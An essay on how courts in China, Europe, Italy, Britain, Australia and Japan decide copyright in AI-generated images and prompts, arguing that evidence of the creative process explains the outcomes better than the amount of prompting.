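The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image* reports that the court ordered Liu only to apologize and pay Li 500 yuan, about $70. Liu had shown that one online seller was offering more than 12,000 AI-generated pictures of women for 9.9 yuan. The court also said that good faith and the public's right to know required Li to clearly label the picture as AI-generated.

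### Chinese courts ask for records

In a later case, the same court refused to protect an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. A content creator said they had made it during a business partnership with a Beijing technology company, which then used it in advertising. The company replied that the two sides had chosen the material and written the prompts together. According to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works*, the creator had no original record of generating the picture and offered only attempts made during the lawsuit to recreate it.

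The court kept to its position in *Li v. Liu* that AI-generated images can have copyright, but said that the claimant has to prove the creative effort. Authors must explain "their creative thinking, the content of their input commands", and how they selected and changed the results, as quoted in China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. The court announced in September 2025 that the decision stood after an appeal.

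Li's video was also a reconstruction, but Li had run an open model with known settings and a known seed, and could repeat the process that had led to the published picture. The new attempts at the cat pendant were neither consistent with the original process nor comparable to it. A court could therefore check Li's account against the picture, but could not check the pendant creator's account in the same way.

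The People's Court in Zhangjiagang, a city in eastern China, applied a similar standard to three images of butterfly-shaped chairs. It required clear records of the process showing that the AI had only assisted and that the user had made distinctive choices, for example by refining prompts and adjusting settings. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the claimant didn't have enough evidence of this. According to PYMNTS, the claimant also couldn't reproduce the original images, even with identical prompts.

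The court took this unpredictability as a further sign that no human had determined the result. That is only partly convincing, because whether a picture can be generated again depends a good deal on the product. Someone who runs a model at home and records the seed can usually regenerate the picture, while a customer of an online service may find that the company has replaced the model, even though the customer may have made just as many choices. An exact repetition proves which inputs led to the picture, but not that a human determined the result, since the picture could be repeated in the same way if the whole prompt had been "chair".

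On 6 November 2025 a Shanghai court held that six sets of Midjourney prompts were not themselves protected by copyright. The claimant had written them in English in 2022 and sued over their copying. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026), the prompts asked for jellyfish, butterflies, mushrooms, koi and similar subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. The images were to look like hand-drawn manuscripts on papyrus, laid out as pages of a biological encyclopedia. McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI Prompts* notes that the court left open whether more elaborate and specific prompts could be protected.

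The Shanghai court found some creative intent in the prompts but no personal character. It considered their descriptions of styles and materials conventional, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. That is hard to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*, where Li's prompt also consisted largely of stock phrases, such as "film grain" and "golden hour". If such phrases have no personal character as text, it is not obvious how they give a picture personal character. A court could answer that Li's claim also rested on the settings and revisions, and that a combination of ordinary choices can be personal. The two rulings don't have to agree, because they concern different works and neither court binds the other. But together they nearly reverse the American position, under which a well-written prompt may be protected by copyright even when the picture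 is not.

### The author's own intellectual creation

In the European Union, a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made this the general test in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish company that copied eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. The court said that nobody can own the individual words, but that an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them, so even eleven words might be protected.

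*Painer* (2011) applied the test to school portraits of Natascha Kampusch, an Austrian girl who was later kidnapped. Newspapers had used the portraits without naming the photographer. The court said that a portrait photographer can make "free and creative choices". She can choose the background, pose and lighting before taking the picture, the framing and angle when taking it, and how to develop it afterwards. Through these choices she can give the picture her "personal touch".

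This test has no separate element of independent creation. The word "own" covers the origin sense, because a creation copied from someone else isn't the author's own. Two people who arrive at the same work without copying can each have rights in it, as in Hand's Keats example. German lawyers call this a double creation.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice explained the test further in *Mio/konektra*, two joined disputes, one over dining tables and one over a modular storage system. It held that a choice isn't creative merely because nothing forced the designer to make it, and that judges must not presume creativity. Judges may consider the designer's intentions and working process, but the object itself must express the creative choices.

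This requirement would weaken an argument like Allen's, which rests on a mental image and at least 624 prompts. Neither would count unless the resulting choices were visible in the picture. The choices must also be the author's. Midjourney could have drawn a fold in a singer's dress differently, but that doesn't mean Allen chose the fold. The test doesn't require the author to make the work by hand, though, so a prompter who could point to enough specific choices in a picture would have a reasonable case.

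The best-known European decision on a prompted picture came from the Municipal Court in Prague in October 2023. The claimant had asked DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a conference room or a law office in Prague, and added "Show just the hands." A law firm then put the picture on its website.

The claimant lost for two reasons. He had offered no evidence, apart from his own statement, that he had made the picture with that prompt. The court also said that the picture was not a work, because no natural person had created it. In the court's view, the prompt might be the picture's theme or idea, but copyright doesn't protect themes or ideas.

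The result is easy to defend on those facts, because a single short prompt left almost everything except the hands to the model. The second reason was broader than the case required. If an AI-generated picture can never be a natural person's creation, the prompt's level of detail is irrelevant, yet the court had only a short prompt to consider. In February 2026 a local court in Munich refused copyright in AI-generated logos, but accepted that a prompter's choices could in principle shape an output enough to make it the prompter's own.

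### Fifteen minutes of Italian Brainrot

In September 2025, Italy's Law 132 amended Article 1 of the Italian copyright law, which now protects creative works of the *human* intellect, even if the author used AI tools, provided that they are "the result of the author's intellectual work" (Serpieri 2025 quotes the Italian text). The article previously referred only to works of the intellect. *Il diritto d'autore e l'intelligenza artificiale* considers the express requirement of human ingenuity, together with new rules on mining text and data with AI, the most important innovation in Law 132.

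The new wording may have changed little in practice. Italy's Supreme Court had already commented on computer-generated art in January 2023, in a dispute over a digital picture of a flower that the broadcaster RAI had used as scenery for the Sanremo song festival. RAI argued that software had made the flower. The judges rejected the argument because RAI had raised it too late, but added that using software doesn't prevent someone from being an author. A court would have to examine how far the tool had absorbed the artist's creative work. Orlando (2023) classes these remarks as *obiter dicta*, like the dictum in *Alfred Bell*.

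An early test of the new wording involved "Italian Brainrot", a set of AI-generated meme creatures, such as a shark in sneakers, with mock-Italian names. A French rights-management company and two creators, from Indonesia and Brazil, asked the Court of Genoa for an urgent order against a line of trading cards, figures, sticker albums and magazines. The court refused on 6 November 2026. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes the decision, relying mainly on the trade news site PPC Land's reading of it.

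The claimants' main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the leading character. It showed seven prompts over about 14 minutes, which the judge summed up as "only 15 minutes". The creator had discarded the result of the seventh prompt. The character is probably Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a bat, since Central Florida Public Media's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) says that its creator used seven prompts. The judge thought the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence but was "not an indication of an authorial work". The claimants had also submitted an unsigned list of characters and a description of the creative process that they could not prove. They had to pay about €8,059 toward the other side's legal fees.

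This was a decision on interim relief, so the claimants only had to show that they probably had a copyright, and they can still try to prove it in a full trial. They have also reserved a claim for unfair competition. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI*, concludes that people must now be able to prove that they authored what they created.

If the judge meant that fifteen minutes was too quick, that is a poor reason for refusing protection. A photographer can make a protected portrait in a second. The EU Court of Justice held in *Football Dataco* (2012) that labor and skill don't make a work original unless they express creativity. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that the court's interpretations bind Italian judges, so "intellectual work" in the new Article 1 can't mean a minimum number of hours. But the short time may be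 fair evidence that the creator decided little, since six prompts leave room for only a few decisions unless they are long and exact.

Serpieri compares prompting with a French case about the artist Maurizio Cattelan. Daniel Druet, a sculptor, had made wax figures for Cattelan's installations and wanted to be recognized as their author. The Paris court of appeal ruled against him in June 2024. In Serpieri's summary, an artist keeps the creative role if the person carrying out the work merely follows the artist's directions, in this case on how to set up and position the sculptures in the exhibition space. The American case about the map printer rests on the same idea, which helps prompters only where the model also merely follows directions. Cattelan decided where the figures stood and how visitors would see them. A prompter who decides as much about the figures in a picture may have a claim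 to their arrangement, but a user who asks for a wooden creature with a bat has decided much less.

The dispute has also reached a court in California. According to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, a French startup represents the creators of several characters against a company that put them in a hit game, and many millions of dollars may be at stake. If the court reaches the question of authorship, it will have to apply *Feist* to the same few prompts.

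### Works without a human author in Britain

A British court stated both senses of independent creation in *University of London Press v. University Tutorial Press* (1916). A rival publisher had reprinted mathematics examination papers. The examiners had drawn on common knowledge, and the questions were hardly new. Justice Peterson held that a work must not be copied from another work and "should originate from the author", and that the papers met both requirements. Courts later summarized the British requirement as skill, labor and judgment, but in *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023) the Court of Appeal confirmed that Britain now uses the EU's test, which it kept when it left the EU.

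Under section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The Act defines such a work as one with no human author, and protects it for 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made, instead of for the author's life plus 70 years. Ireland, India, New Zealand and Hong Kong have similar provisions.

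A British prompter can therefore claim to be the picture's author in the ordinary sense if the prompts determined enough of it, and otherwise can claim to have made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The second claim depends on having caused the work to exist, which is not enough under American law, so a picture that would have no owner in the United States can have one in Britain.

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work as its author. Typing a prompt is one of the arrangements behind a picture, but so is training the model, which weakens the prompter's claim. The nearest decision, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned the images displayed by a pool video game during play. The judge held that the game's designer had made the arrangements and that the player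 had contributed nothing artistic. Prompters have a stronger claim than the player, who was trying to pot a ball rather than make a picture, but no British court seems to have applied the section to a generative model.

The other weakness of section 9(3) is that the Act protects only original artistic works, and a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a picture with no human author can be anyone's intellectual creation. Either section 9(3) has a lower standard that the Act doesn't mention, or it gives an owner to works that never qualify for protection. The British government decided in 2022 to leave the section alone, but in a consultation that began in December 2024 it leaned toward abolishing the section unless someone could show that it was useful. Abolition would not affect people who can show that they are authors in the ordinary sense.

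Australia inherited British copyright law but has no equivalent of section 9(3). Its courts look for "independent intellectual effort" by a human. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused copyright in telephone directories because software had done most of the compiling, which left them without a human author. Rural's directory had failed for a different reason, its lack of creativity. In *Who owns brainrot*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, a commentator named Hawthorne argues that a character made from a single prompt may not meet the standard, but that skill and labor spread over about 900 prompts might. The 2010 case suggests some caution about this, because many people had worked on the directories but not on giving them their final form.

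### Japan and the 20,000 prompts

Japan's Copyright Act protects works that creatively express thoughts or sentiments. As in Europe, whether a work was created independently of other works matters mainly in infringement cases. In its 1978 decision on the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo", the Supreme Court held that a composer who didn't know an earlier song had not reproduced it, even if the two were alike.

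In March 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published non-binding guidance on AI. According to The Tokyo Ticker, it says that parts a person creatively adds to an output are normally protected, and that protection for the rest depends on a case-by-case examination of the human input. Under the guidance, detailed instructions that amount to creative expression make authorship more likely, while long instructions that convey only ideas do not. The number of attempts has no effect in itself, and merely choosing among outputs does not support a claim of authorship, but repeatedly generating a picture, examining it and correcting the prompt may.

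This treatment of repetition is more careful than the comparison with dice, but it doesn't specify how precise the corrections have to be, which is the hardest part.

A case in Chiba, near Tokyo, could test the guidance. In November 2025 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police had referred a man to prosecutors for using someone else's AI-generated picture on a book cover without permission. The person who made the picture with Stable Diffusion said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The police evidently thought the picture was a copyrighted work, but their opinion is not a ruling, and the number of prompts alone would not decide the question under the guidance.

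### The test, the input or the proof

The amount of prompting does not explain the results of the cases that reached a court:

| Case | What the claimant relied on | Evidence of the process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Li v. Liu* | Four generations with revised words and settings | A repetition the court could check | Protected |
| Cat pendant, Beijing | Prompts perhaps written jointly | Later attempts that didn't match | Refused |
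| Butterfly chairs, Zhangjiagang | Prompts for three images | Too little, and no repetition | Refused |
| Contract signing, Prague | One short prompt | The claimant's own statement | Refused |
| Italian Brainrot, Genoa | Six prompts and a discarded seventh | A reconstructed chat session | Interim order refused |

The claimants' proof explains these outcomes better than the number of generations does. Li won with four generations while the Brainrot creators lost with six, but Li was the only claimant whose account a court could test against the picture. Better records might have changed the result in the two Chinese refusals.

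Records of the prompting would probably not have been enough to establish authorship in Genoa or Prague. The Genoa judge had a version of the session and still saw no sign of authorship in it. The Prague court would have regarded the claimant's prompt as an idea even if he had proved that he typed it. A record can only show what a person contributed, and a court must still decide whether that contribution amounts to authorship under the law.

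Anyone can write a plausible series of prompts after seeing a picture, so judges have good reason to prefer logs that a service saved when the picture was made. The Beijing court recommended that AI platforms keep such logs, according to Linklaters. But a rule that depends on these logs favors companies and careful professionals over a teenager who makes a meme on a phone, even if the teenager made more of the choices. A painter may have no records either, but judges rarely ask for them because they assume that whoever held the brush determined the strokes.

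The legal test determines what a claimant's records must show. Li's video persuaded the court in Beijing, but the US Copyright Office would very likely have refused registration on the same evidence. The video would have proved that Li wrote the prompt and chose the settings, but also that the model supplied the lines and colors. Allen would have trouble in both countries. Even if a Chinese judge accepted that hundreds of revisions can express a person's aesthetic choices, the Beijing court now requires claimants to disclose what they typed, and Allen has kept his prompts secret.
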